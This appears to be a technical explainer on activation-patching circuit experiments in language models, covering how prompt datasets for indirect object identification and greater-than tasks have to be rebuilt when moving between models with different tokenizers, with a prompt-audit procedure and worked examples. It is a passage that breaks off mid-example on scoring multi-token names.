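# Rebuilding counterfactual prompt datasets when a circuit experiment moves to a model with a different tokenizer

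## Circuit experiments and the prompts they depend on

A circuit experiment is a way to find which internal parts of a language model carry out a particular task. The experimenter runs the model on two nearly identical prompts, copies some internal values from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. A circuit is the subset of the model's components and connections that the experimenter then claims carries out the task.

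Two sets of prompts dominate circuit experiments, and both were written for GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how the model works out who receives an object in a sentence about two people. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies how it picks an end year later than a start year. Both teams chose names and numbers to suit how GPT-2 splits text into tokens. Other model families split text differently, so anyone who looks for these circuits in a new model (the target model) has to rebuild the prompts that revealed them in the old one (the source model). Their choices in rebuilding the prompts can change the result.

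### Tokens, heads and circuits

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which tends to give frequent strings their own token and build rare strings from several. A word or number's split is the sequence of tokens the tokenizer produces for it. In GPT-2, a common first name is usually one token and a rare one is two or more. The token includes the space before a word, so " Mary" with the space and "Mary" without it are separate vocabulary entries.

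Each token enters the model as a vector at its own position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers that read these vectors and add to them, and the running sum at a position is called the residual stream. Each layer has 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information between positions by putting weights on the current and earlier positions ("attending" to them) and copying a transformed mixture of their vectors to the current position. An MLP works on one position at a time. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

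Every internal value, or activation, is identified by a component and a token position. Copying an activation from one prompt to another makes sense only if the token position plays the same role in both.

### One patching experiment, in both directions

Activation patching means running a model on one prompt while overwriting chosen activations with those from another run. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works with a pair that differs in a single name. The clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right continuation is " Mary". In the corrupted prompt it is Mary who gives the bag, and the right continuation is " John". For either prompt x, the score is the logit difference:

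LD(x) = logit(" Mary" | x) − logit(" John" | x)

If the model does the task, LD is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. Softmax divides by the same total for every token, so the total cancels in the ratio P(" Mary") / P(" John"), and LD equals the logarithm of that ratio.

Patching clean activations into the corrupted run goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save all its activations.
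2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record LD.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, for instance the residual stream at one layer and one position, with the saved clean value. Record LD again.
4. Repeat for every layer and position, and see which patches move LD towards its clean value.

Some of the outcomes follow from the architecture alone. GPT-2's heads attend only to the current and earlier positions, so the activations are identical until the two prompts diverge, and patching before that point does nothing. Patching the second "John" before the first layer restores the clean answer completely, since that name is the only difference between the prompts. Patching the final position after the last layer also restores it completely, since the logits are computed from there. The experimenter learns from the layers in between, where patches at the name lose their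 effect and patches at the final position gain it, because attention heads somewhere in those layers have moved the information from the name to the final position.

The reverse direction puts corrupted activations into the clean run and looks for patches that break the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising and call patching clean activations into the corrupted run denoising. They warn that the two are not symmetric, since denoising shows that an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising shows that it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose a component C needs the right input from both A and B. Denoising A alone does not restore the answer, because B is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks it. If C needs the right input from only one of them, denoising either restores the answer, and noising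 one alone changes nothing because the other still supplies the right input.

The two prompts are kept this similar so that patching isolates the parts of GPT-2 that track which name comes next. Much of the model's processing is the same for both prompts, such as identifying the text as English or predicting a name after "gave the bag to". *How to think about activation patching* explains that the activations for this shared processing are nearly the same in both runs, so swapping them has little effect. The logit difference helps in the same way, because equal increases to both names' logits cancel out. However, the corrupted run already favours " John", so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that logit and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately.

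### Indirect object identification

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling the slots from a list of 100 English first names and hand-made lists of 20 common places and objects. Every word on those lists is a single GPT-2 token. Each template comes in two name orders, ABBA and BABA, where A is the indirect object and B is the subject. The completed example above is ABBA, and swapping its first two names makes it BABA. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the indirect object and the subject, or odds of roughly 35 to 1, and it ranked the indirect object higher 99.3% of the time.

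The account of the circuit rests on five role positions, that is, token positions defined by their function in the prompt. IO is the indirect object, S1 and S2 are the two mentions of the subject, S1+1 is the token right after S1, and END is the last token. Nanda's pair shows how the roles can move while the words stay put:

| Token position | Clean prompt | Role | Corrupted prompt | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
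| 2 | John | S1 | John | IO |
| 3 | and | S1+1 | and | |
| 4 | Mary | IO | Mary | S1 |
| 5 | went | | went | S1+1 |
| 10 | John | S2 | Mary | S2 |
| 14 | to | END | to | END |

Changing one name turned a BABA prompt into an ABBA prompt and shortened the distance from S1 to S2 from eight tokens to six.

Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate-token heads attend from S2 back to S1 and detect that the name has occurred before. Induction heads at S2 detect the repeat less directly, by matching S2 to a copy of S1's identity that previous-token heads have written into position S1+1. S-inhibition heads at END then attend to S2 and pass the signal that the name is a repeat to the name-mover heads, which also act at END. Name-mover heads copy whichever name they attend to into the output, and the inhibition signal steers them away from the subject, so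 they copy the indirect object. Negative name movers lower the logit of the correct answer, and backup name movers take over when the ordinary ones fail. When Wang and colleagues removed all the main name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other components compensated for the loss, so noising can miss the contribution of the components it disrupts.

The S-inhibition heads transmit two things, the identity of the subject's token and the position of S1. To separate them, the authors patched in outputs from prompts that had reversed one signal or the other. Reversing only the position signal took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing only the token signal left it at 1.77. A simple sum fits all six combinations with a mean error of 7% of the original score:

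LD ≈ 2.31 × S_pos + 0.99 × S_tok

Here S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. S_tok is defined the same way, except that it is 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more than identity, and positions in GPT-2 are counted in tokens. Patching from prompts with a longer opening but the same S1–S2 distance barely changed the score (3.57 against 3.56). The authors concluded that the absolute position of the names doesn't matter. They expect that most of the signal is the distance between S1 and S2, though they had not confirmed this.

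Wang and colleagues made their corrupted prompts by keeping the template and putting in three unrelated names, rather than swapping one name, so that no name repeats and no answer stands out. They used these prompts for path patching, a refinement of activation patching in which a patched head can influence only one chosen later component. This separates the head's direct effect on that component from its effect through other heads. They also used the prompts to remove heads, replacing a head's output at each position with its average at that position over three-name prompts from the same template. With everything outside the circuit removed this way, the circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a share known as faithfulness.

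These results apply to prompts with one particular structure. When the authors added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object a second time, the logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23 and the model ranked the subject first in 23.4% of cases. They note that their analysis does not cover the model's behaviour on such sentences.

### Greater-than

In the greater-than task, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 32. Hanna and colleagues used the template "The <noun> lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the century and YY is the start year within it. They filled the noun slot with 120 nouns for things that have a duration.

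Hanna and colleagues explicitly chose their years to suit GPT-2's tokenizer. It has single tokens for frequent years, including multiples of 100 and years in the 20th century, and splits rarer ones into two two-digit tokens. A prompt that stops after "17" leaves the model to finish the year with one more token. But "1700" is a single token in ordinary text, so "17" is never followed by a separate "00" there, and a low probability for "00" would not be evidence about arithmetic. Hanna and colleagues therefore dropped all single-token years. They also dropped the lowest and highest remaining start year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer that GPT-2 would naturally produce.

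The paper's description of the year pool is not quite consistent. Centuries 11 to 17 with start years 02 to 98 allow at most 679 combinations, but the evaluation draws on 768 valid years between 1000 and 1899. The released code is a better source than the text for anyone reproducing the set of years.

Since many answers are correct, a difference between two logits won't do. The score is a probability difference, where p(y) is the probability of the two-digit token y:

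PD = Σ p(y) for y > YY − Σ p(y) for y ≤ YY

The score runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small reached 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. A model could score well by always answering "99", so a second metric, p(YY+1) − p(YY−1), measures how sharply the probability rises around the start year. GPT-2 small scored 6.0% on this metric.

The corrupted prompt replaces YY with 01, so "1732" becomes "1701". A component that normally raises the probability of every year above 32 now does so for every year above 01, and some of that probability goes to wrong answers. The effect should be large for a start year like 1790 and slight for 1703, where nearly every answer is correct. In the IOI pair, by contrast, the swap reverses the answer.

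The circuit consists of seven attention heads and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11. The heads attend from the last token to the YY position and copy information about the start year to the last token. The MLPs, chiefly those of layers 9 to 11, then raise the probability of later years. When Hanna and colleagues gave the real prompts only to the circuit and 01-prompts to the rest of the model, the probability difference was still 72.7%.

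Two of the seven heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the IOI circuit, and the way the years split into tokens suggests why. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The prompt's last token, "17", is also the first half of the start year, where it is followed by YY.

### Where the designs depend on the tokenizer

Wang and colleagues mention in an appendix that they used single-token words to keep the sequences aligned, and Hanna and colleagues explain why they excluded single-token years. Both designs also depend on GPT-2's tokenizer in other ways.

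| Task | Property of the GPT-2 prompts | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Each name is one token | IO, S1 and S2 are single positions, and one logit stands for a whole name |
| IOI | Every name follows a space, because each template opens with another word | S1 and S2 are the same token, so the duplicate-token heads can match them |
| IOI | Places and objects are one token | Prompts from one template have equal length, so activations can be averaged by position |
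| IOI | The token after S1 belongs to the next word | Position S1+1, where the induction heads look, lies outside the name |
| IOI | Template and name order fix the S1–S2 distance | The position signal is comparable across names |
| Greater-than | Years split after the century | The prompt can stop at "17", and one token completes the year |
| Greater-than | YY is one token | A single position holds the start year, and the 01 swap changes only that position |
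| Greater-than | 00 to 99 are all single tokens | The score can sum over next-token probabilities |
| Greater-than | The century token occurs twice | Induction heads can find YY |
| Greater-than | The excluded years come from GPT-2's vocabulary | Every remaining answer is one GPT-2 would naturally produce |

When most of these properties fail, the experiment still runs to the end and produces numbers. For example, if a name splits into two tokens, code that finds S1+1 by adding one to the index of the name's first token will land on the second half of the name. Code that scores only the first token of each name will report a logit difference of exactly zero whenever both names begin with the same token.

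### The move to GPT-2 medium

The first attempts to find these circuits in another model stayed within the GPT-2 family. Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, and found a sparse set of heads acting directly on the output, though not all of them attended to the two names. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) did the full analysis with 1,000 IOI prompts in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. GPT-2 medium favoured the indirect object on every prompt, and they found every kind of component described in the original paper, but the negative name movers behaved differently. In GPT-2 small, these heads attend to names in general and work against the right answer, whereas the only active one in GPT-2 medium, head 19.1, attends to S2 and helps by pushing the subject down. It contributed more to the logit difference than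 any other head.

Merullo and colleagues also generated 200 greater-than prompts with Hanna and colleagues' code. As in earlier work, attention heads attended to the last two digits of the start year, and later MLPs did most of the comparing.

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium share one tokenizer, so every one-token name stayed one token and every year split where it had before. The old code for IOI and greater-than therefore produced valid prompts for the new model. Merullo and colleagues did have to account for tokenization in their own tasks. They adapted a question-answering task about coloured objects so that its prompts always had the same token length, and for a task on capital cities they kept only the 47 countries whose name and capital are both single tokens.

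Even so, the IOI prompts changed between papers. In Merullo and colleagues' worked example, the two prompts in a patching pair differ only at S2, as in Nanda's, whereas Wang and colleagues replaced all the names. Swapping one name makes the opposite answer correct, while using three unrelated names leaves no correct answer, so the sizes of the patching effects can't be compared directly between the Merullo and Wang papers. The evidence for the behaviour of head 19.1 is stronger, because its attention to S2 is visible on the clean prompts alone.

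## How tokenizers split names, years and numbers

A tokenizer first uses a fixed pattern to divide text into chunks, roughly words, numbers and punctuation marks. It then uses byte-pair encoding to build tokens inside each chunk. Model families differ in both stages. Whether a name stays whole depends on the vocabulary that byte-pair encoding has learned. In most newer families, the pattern alone determines how a number is split.

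### Byte-pair encoding

Byte-pair encoding learns its vocabulary from a body of training text. According to *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), it starts with single characters (strictly, bytes), counts every pair of neighbours, and adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It merges that pair into the new token throughout the text and counts again, repeating until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. To tokenize new text, it starts from characters again and applies the merges in the order it learned them.

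Suppose the first three merges are a + r, ar + d and c + k. The surname "Rickard" then goes from R·i·c·k·a·r·d to R·i·c·k·ar·d, then R·i·c·k·ard, then R·i·ck·ard. Later merges may join the first three pieces into "Rick". Matt Rickard reports in *The Problems with Tokenization in LLMs* that the real GPT tokenizer splits his name into "Matt", " Rick" and "ard". No merge joins the last two pieces, presumably because the surname was too rare in the training text.

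GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries (*Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, 2025). Other developers chose different vocabulary sizes and training texts, so you can't reliably predict how a rare name will split in one model family from how it splits in another. Common words can also split differently. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) reports that GPT-2's tokenizer needs 14% fewer tokens for English text than Llama's, which has a vocabulary of 32,000. Some words that GPT-2 keeps whole must therefore split in Llama, so the places and objects in an IOI template need checking as much as the names.

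### The pattern that groups digits

The first stage, pre-tokenization, uses a pattern to split text into chunks. Byte-pair encoding cannot merge across chunks, so the pattern limits what can become a token. Dagan and colleagues give the example of the date 2022, which a tokenizer may store as one token but which always becomes 2·0·2·2 if the pattern separates digits. GPT-2's pattern allows any number of consecutive digits in a chunk, whereas GPT-4's allows at most three.

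Without a limit, numbers get the same treatment as words: frequent ones have their own token and the rest break up irregularly. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) maps the first 10,000 integers in GPT-2's vocabulary. Every integer up to 521 is a single token, and so is every year from 1930 to 2020. Neighbouring numbers can split in three different ways:

- 2249 becomes 2·249
- 2250 becomes 22·50
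- 2251 becomes 225·1

GPT-2 therefore has no rule that guarantees the split the greater-than task needs, like 17·32.

*Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) describes the two rules that most newer model families follow. Earlier Llama models, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi give each digit its own token, so 2164 becomes 2·1·6·4. Llama 3 and GPT-4 have a token for every number from 0 to 999 and split longer numbers into blocks of three from the left, so 2164 becomes 216·4 and 21645 becomes 216·45. Under either rule, researchers can predict how a number's digits will split without checking the vocabulary file.

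The grouping also affects how well a model calculates. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits. They wrote the numbers either without commas, which grouped the digits in threes from the left, or with commas, which grouped them from the right, by thousands and millions. With eight worked examples in the prompt, commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, and other separators worked about as well. When the answer had more digits than either number being added, accuracy without commas was 8.25%. In almost all the errors, the first three digits were right but the fourth, which begins the answer's second token, was wrong. A model whose tokenizer groups digits from the left may therefore add by a different method from one whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, and this alone could make their arithmetic circuits differ.

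### Splits in six families

The table separates tokens with dots and omits any space before the word or number. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) checked that each of their 166 first names, including "John", is one token in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. GPT-2's number splits come from the map of its vocabulary and, for 1732, from Hanna and colleagues. The other number splits follow from each model family's digit rule. A dash marks a split that has to be looked up in the vocabulary.

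| Tokenizer | John | 32 | 100 | 1732 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | John | 32 | 100 | 17·32 | 1945 |
| Llama 2 | – | 3·2 | 1·0·0 | 1·7·3·2 | 1·9·4·5 |
| Llama 3 | John | 32 | 100 | 173·2 | 194·5 |
| Gemma | John | 3·2 | 1·0·0 | 1·7·3·2 | 1·9·4·5 |
| Qwen2.5 | John | 3·2 | 1·0·0 | 1·7·3·2 | 1·9·4·5 |
| Mistral | – | 3·2 | 1·0·0 | 1·7·3·2 | 1·9·4·5 |

The table has no column for rare names because no rule predicts how they split. It also has no rows for OLMo or GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer the Pythia models use, because both leave the grouping of digits to byte-pair encoding, as GPT-2 does. The split has to be looked up for each number.

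Only GPT-2 splits 1732 after the century, as the greater-than prompt requires. Llama 3 matches GPT-2 on small numbers but splits the year in a different place.

A model can represent two numbers differently even when they have the same token count. Llama 3 uses one token each for 9, 10, 99 and 100. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured the distances between a model's internal vectors for different numbers. In Llama 3, numbers on opposite sides of 10 were further apart than their sizes alone would predict, and this effect was 12.7 times as large at 100. Cacioli suggests that extra tokens amplify the effect in other models, but Llama 3 had the largest increase even though it uses no extra token at 100. Swapping 95 for 105 in a Llama 3 prompt keeps every position aligned but also changes the number of digits, and that difference shows up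 in the model's activations.

### Does GPT-2 keep two- and three-digit numbers whole?

Published sources conflict on whether GPT-2 encodes numbers as single tokens. Mueller and colleagues write that GPT-2 and Llama encode numeric answers as single tokens. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write that GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 split most two- and three-digit numbers into multiple tokens, and give this as a reason for running arithmetic experiments only on Llama 3.1.

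Rai and colleagues' claim does not match GPT-2's vocabulary. GPT-2 has single tokens for all 90 two-digit numbers and for the 422 numbers from 100 to 521. Together these make up 512 (52%) of the 990 two- and three-digit numbers, and some larger numbers also have their own token. The statement in *MIB* is true for its own dataset, because the operands have at most two digits and no sum exceeds 198. Rai and colleagues are right that Qwen2.5 splits every number into digits. Their decision to leave out GPT-2 is also still justified, because it scored 0.0% on every version of their arithmetic task.

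These counts are for numbers without a leading space. *bpe blues +*, an analysis of how GPT-2 tokenizes numerals, found that every one- and two-digit number is also a single token with a leading space. A three-digit answer such as " 141" still has to be checked separately.

### Borrowed tokenizers

Developers often reuse an existing tokenizer, and the new model then splits text the same way as the old one. Dagan and colleagues point out, for example, that Code Llama uses the tokenizer from Llama 2, which came from the original Llama.

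The first OLMo models and OLMoE very probably inherit GPT-NeoX's tokenizer in the same way, with a few added tokens for masking personal data. Singh and Strouse list OLMo's 2024 tokenizer as plain byte-pair encoding with no digit rule, which is consistent with this but does not prove it, since GPT-2's tokenizer has the same description. Comparing the patterns and the ordered lists of merges in the released tokenizer files would settle the question. If both are identical, the two tokenizers split ordinary English identically, and prompts written for Pythia need no new words.

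The comparison has to use the exact release, because a model family can change its tokenizer while keeping its name. Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 splits them into blocks of three. OLMo 2 also has a different tokenizer from the first OLMo.

### The space before a word

GPT-2 has separate vectors for a word with and without a leading space, so it has to learn from its training text that " Mary" and "Mary" are the same name.

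In a prompt that opens with a name, such as "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first "John" has no space before it and the second does. The two mentions of the subject, S1 and S2, are therefore different tokens, and the duplicate-token heads may fail to match them. Mueller and colleagues tested each of their names in the phrase "I am {name}", which covers a name in the middle of a sentence but not one that opens the prompt or follows a quotation mark.

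Some tokenizers join a space to the word after it but not to a number. GPT-2's pattern lets a run of digits include the space before it, so " 32" is one token. GPT-4's pattern, which OpenAI publishes in its tiktoken library, allows this for words but not for digits, as do the patterns of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In those models, "year 1732" has a separate space token between "year" and the first digit. Cacioli also counted a leading-space token in Mistral, where 9 takes two tokens and 10 takes three. Code that assumes the first digit is the token right after "year" would patch the space instead.

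### A prompt that ends in a space

A template can easily end with a stray space, as in "John gave a drink to ". No word follows the space, so GPT-2's tokenizer makes it a separate token. The END position now holds the space rather than "to", and the correct next token is "Mary" without a space. This sequence is very rare in GPT-2's training data, because in ordinary text the space is part of the name's token, so the model's predictions are likely to be worse. Code that still scores " Mary" will also be scoring a continuation with two spaces before the name.

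A Llama 3 prompt may need a trailing space when the answer is a number. In "10 + 50 = 60", a separate space token comes between the equals sign and "60". If the prompt stops at the equals sign, the score for "60" comes from the position where the model would normally predict the space.

### The beginning-of-sequence token

The tokenizers for Llama, Mistral and Gemma normally add a special beginning-of-sequence token before the first word of every text, while Qwen2.5's does not. The GPT-2 tokenizer code in LiBai, a library for training large models, adds none by default, but some interpretability tools put GPT-2's end-of-text token there. Encoding an empty string returns one token if the setup adds a token at the start, and nothing if it doesn't.

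The extra token at the start of the prompt moves every other token one position later. In "When John and Mary went to the store", counting from zero, "John" is at position 1 without the extra token and position 2 with it. A script that reuses positions from a run without the token would patch "When" instead of "John" in a run with it. The distance from S1 to S2 stays the same because both shift by one.

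Leaving out the special token at the start of the prompt can also change the activations. Attention heads with nothing useful to copy often attend to the first position. If a model always had the special token there during training, removing it puts an ordinary word in that position. Clean and corrupted runs must use the same setting, and a comparison with a published result should use the original experiment's setting.

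### Auditing the prompts

Most of the audit needs only the tokenizer, so it can cover every prompt in a dataset before the first patching run.

1. Load the tokenizer released with the exact model, and record its version and whether it adds a beginning-of-sequence token.
2. Put each candidate word into its template and encode the whole prompt with the settings the experiment will use. Encoding the word alone can give a different split because of the space before it.
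3. Find the tokens that cover the word. Many tokenizer libraries can return the character range of each token, which is safer than searching for the word's token number.
4. Record the number of tokens in the word and the positions of its first and last token.
5. Assign the role positions from these records. If S1 has several tokens, S1+1 is the position after the last of them.
6. Check that S1 and S2 consist of the same tokens, and that prompts from one template have the same length and the same role positions.
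7. Encode the prompt together with each answer that the experiment will score, and compare the result with the prompt alone.

Step 7 checks that the answer token has the form in which the model would produce it. Write E(x) for the token sequence of a text x, p for the prompt and a for the answer, including any space before it. The answer is a valid single-token continuation if

E(p + a) = E(p) followed by one token t

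That token t is the one to score. The correct and wrong answers must also have different values of t. In the examples below, ␣ stands for a space that has its own token.

| Tokenizer | End of prompt | Answer | End of the combined text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | "drink to" | " Mary" | to· Mary | Valid |
| GPT-2 | "drink to " | "Mary" | to· Mary | Fails: the prompt's last token, the space, has joined the name |
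| GPT-2 | "the year 17" | "00" | year· 1700 | Fails: 1700 is one token |
| Llama 3 | "the year 17" | "33" | year·␣·173·3 | Fails: the prompt's last token, 17, is gone |
| Llama 3 | "10 + 50 =" | " 60" | =·␣·60 | Fails: the answer adds two tokens |

These failures are easy to miss when patching, because the model still assigns a logit to whatever token the code asks for.

A last check does require running the model on a few dozen prompts and listing the ten most probable next tokens for each. If the expected name appears in a different form, or a lone space ranks first where a number should be, the answer token is wrong. The correct name doesn't have to rank first. Mueller and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B produced the indirect object as its top prediction on 71% of IOI prompts, but always ranked it above the subject.

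## Rebuilding the name set for indirect object identification

The audit shows which names are a single token in the target model. The experimenter can then keep only names that are one token in every model under study, make a separate one-token list for each model, or use multi-token names and adapt the score. The first two options preserve the structure of the original IOI prompts. Multi-token names change what several heads in the circuit have to do, so using them is closer to running a new experiment than to repeating the old one.

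### One list for every model

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) uses a shared word list to compare Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Its IOI prompts draw on 42 names, 6 places and 6 objects, each a single token in all three tokenizers. The tokenizers split the prompts in the same places, so differences in tokenization cannot explain Xu's finding that different heads mattered in each model.

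This check was easier to pass than it sounds, because OLMo and OLMoE very probably inherit Pythia's tokenizer. It also left out GPT-2's tokenizer. A shared name list should cover the source model too, because the experimenter will want to run the rebuilt prompts on it to see whether the original result holds. If some names split into multiple tokens in the source model, this back-port control can fail for that reason alone.

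A shared list can still be long. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran 497,583 first names, mainly from Florida's voter register, through 12 tokenizers. Of these, 23,095 were one token in at least one tokenizer and 4,052 were one token in all 12. Some will be poor choices because, like "Will" or "Mark", they are also ordinary words, but Wang and colleagues needed only 100 names, so a shortage is rarely the problem.

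The MIB benchmark uses the same word list for all four of its models. Mueller and colleagues took some of the words from the original IOI dataset, generated the rest with ChatGPT and checked them by hand. They fill 43 templates with 166 first names, 247 places and 319 objects. All the names passed the "I am {name}" check.

Mueller and colleagues split the templates and words into four non-overlapping sets for training, validation, public testing and private testing. A circuit found on the training prompts therefore has to work with new names in new sentences. This guards against a circuit that handles only particular names, but every name is still a single token.

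MIB's single-token check covers only the names. One of its examples has "car dealership" as the place, so two prompts from the same template can differ in length. This doesn't matter when swapping activations within a pair, because both prompts keep the same place and object. It would be a problem when averaging activations by position across MIB prompts, as Wang and colleagues did with their own prompts.

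### A separate list for each model

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) filtered names separately for each model. For each one, the study sampled 500 sentences from a public set of 26 million IOI sentences and required both names to be one token in that model, so that the logit difference would be unambiguous. This gives each model as many names as its vocabulary allows, and adding another model doesn't shrink the lists for the others. Nayeem and Rafiei's counts of one-token names range from 4,998 in DeepSeek's tokenizer to 20,020 in Aya's.

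The drawback is that the models are no longer tested on the same sentences. Venkatesh reports that the IOI circuit is more concentrated in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, and using different names could also contribute to such a gap.

Another experiment in the same study shows that a per-model list and a shared list can give very different circuits in the same model. Venkatesh tested recall of facts on the list that each model answered correctly and on the smaller list that every model in its family answered correctly. For Pythia-6.9B, removing 4 heads was enough to do 80% of the possible damage on the model's own 357 facts, but it took 93 heads on the 84 shared facts. For Qwen2.5-7B, removing one head was enough on either list. The two lists differ in difficulty rather than in token count, so these figures don't predict the effect of changing names.

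A sensible compromise is to give each model its own list, include a common set of names in every list, and report the result on that set separately. If a difference between models disappears on the common set, the names probably caused it.

### A two-token name in the circuit

Nayeem and Rafiei give "Emilee" as a name that a tokenizer may split into Emi·lee, while "Emily" stays whole. Put into an IOI prompt, it gives 16 tokens:

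When·John·and·Emi·lee·went·to·the·store·,·Emi·lee·gave·a·drink·to

Counting from zero, the first mention of the subject (S1) is at positions 3 and 4, the second (S2) is at positions 10 and 11, and END is at position 15. Wang and colleagues used only one-token names, so the steps below are predictions based on how the heads behave on those names.

**Duplicate detection.** A duplicate-token head can now match the second "Emi" to the first and the second "lee" to the first, but neither match shows that the whole name is repeated. If the indirect object were "Ashlee", split as Ash·lee, the "lee" in the second "Emilee" would also match the "lee" in "Ashlee". If both names began with "Emi", the "Emi" at position 10 would also match both names.

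**The S1+1 position.** When "Emilee" is split into "Emi" and "lee", an induction head at the second "Emi" attends to the first "lee", the token that followed "Emi" earlier. This helps the model finish spelling the name. The head attends to "went", the token after the whole name, only from the second "lee". The computation that involves S2 and S1+1 when names are one token is now spread over two pairs of positions, and patching just one pair may underestimate its effect.

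S-inhibition heads at END attend to S2, which now has two positions. GPT-2's heads can't attend to later tokens, so the vector at position 10 contains "Emi" but nothing about "lee", and only position 11 can represent the full name. If the S-inhibition heads read from position 11, code that defines S2 as the name's first token will measure little effect in the layers where they act, and the target model will seem to have no S-inhibition heads.

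The signal itself may also change. Wang and colleagues traced its position component to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching those heads' outputs with a reversed position signal produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that came from patching the S-inhibition heads directly. A change in where these earlier heads attend could therefore affect the name movers.

How much it matters depends on what the position signal encodes. Wang and colleagues expect it to be mostly the distance from S1 to S2 in tokens. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes it differently, as a signal to avoid whichever name came first or second. Longer names alter the distance but not the order. For the sentence above, the distances between the first tokens of S1 and S2 are:

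| Names | ABBA (indirect object first) | BABA (subject first) |
|---|---|---|
| Both one token | 6 | 8 |
| Two-token indirect object | 6 | 9 |
| Two-token subject | 7 | 9 |
| Both two tokens | 7 | 10 |

With one-token names, a distance of 6 means the subject came second and a distance of 8 means it came first. A two-token subject in an ABBA prompt produces a distance of 7, halfway between the two. If the model relies on distance, this could weaken the signal even though the sentence is no harder to understand.

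The table also suggests a test of the two accounts. In a BABA prompt, a two-token indirect object raises the distance from 8 to 9 without changing the subject or the order of the names. The experimenter can patch the S-inhibition outputs from that prompt into its one-token partner. A clear drop in the logit difference would favour the distance account. No drop would favour the order account, unless the distance signal still works when it is off by one token.

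When the roles are reversed and "Emilee" is the indirect object, the right next token is "Emi". Wang and colleagues checked that name movers copy names by passing each name's early-layer vector through the head's output weights. The name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A head that copies single tokens like this has to attend to "Emi", because if it attends to "lee", it will promote "lee" instead.

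Some models have heads that copy multi-token words differently from ordinary induction heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) gave models a random string of tokens followed by a multi-token word, and then the same string again. Where the word was due to reappear, they patched each head's output into a run with a different first half and measured whether this raised the probability of the word's second token. A head that raises it must carry information about more than the next token. The heads that raised it most tended to attend to the end of the word, whereas ordinary induction heads attend to the next token to be copied. The two groups overlapped little in any of the four models tested, from the Llama, OLMo and Pythia families. The test words included full names such as "Paul Chambers".

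A model might therefore copy "Mary" with one set of heads and "Emilee" with another. An experimenter who used two-token names could then find different copying heads from those in GPT-2, even if the target model had the same circuit as GPT-2 for one-token names. The circuit would appear not to replicate because the experimenter had tested a different kind of copying.

### Scoring the first token or the whole name

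*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small's errors on IOI, lists single-token answers among its reasons for choosing the task, because they make success easy to score. With longer names, the simplest score is still the logit difference between the two first tokens. The alternative is to score the whole name. A name's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so for a name with tokens t₁ to tₙ after prompt x:

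log P(name | x) = log P(t₁ | x) + log P(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The whole-name score is then

W(x) = log P(indirect object | x) − log P(subject | x)

For one-token names, W equals the ordinary logit difference. For longer names, computing W requires log-probabilities rather than raw logits, because the later tokens of the two names follow different first tokens, so their softmax denominators don't cancel. It usually also requires two runs per prompt, one with each name appended.

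Suppose that a tokenizer splits "Marisa" into Mar·isa and "Marlene" into Mar·lene, and the prompt is "When Marisa and Marlene went to the store, Marlene gave a drink to". The first-token score is

logit(" Mar") − logit(" Mar") = 0

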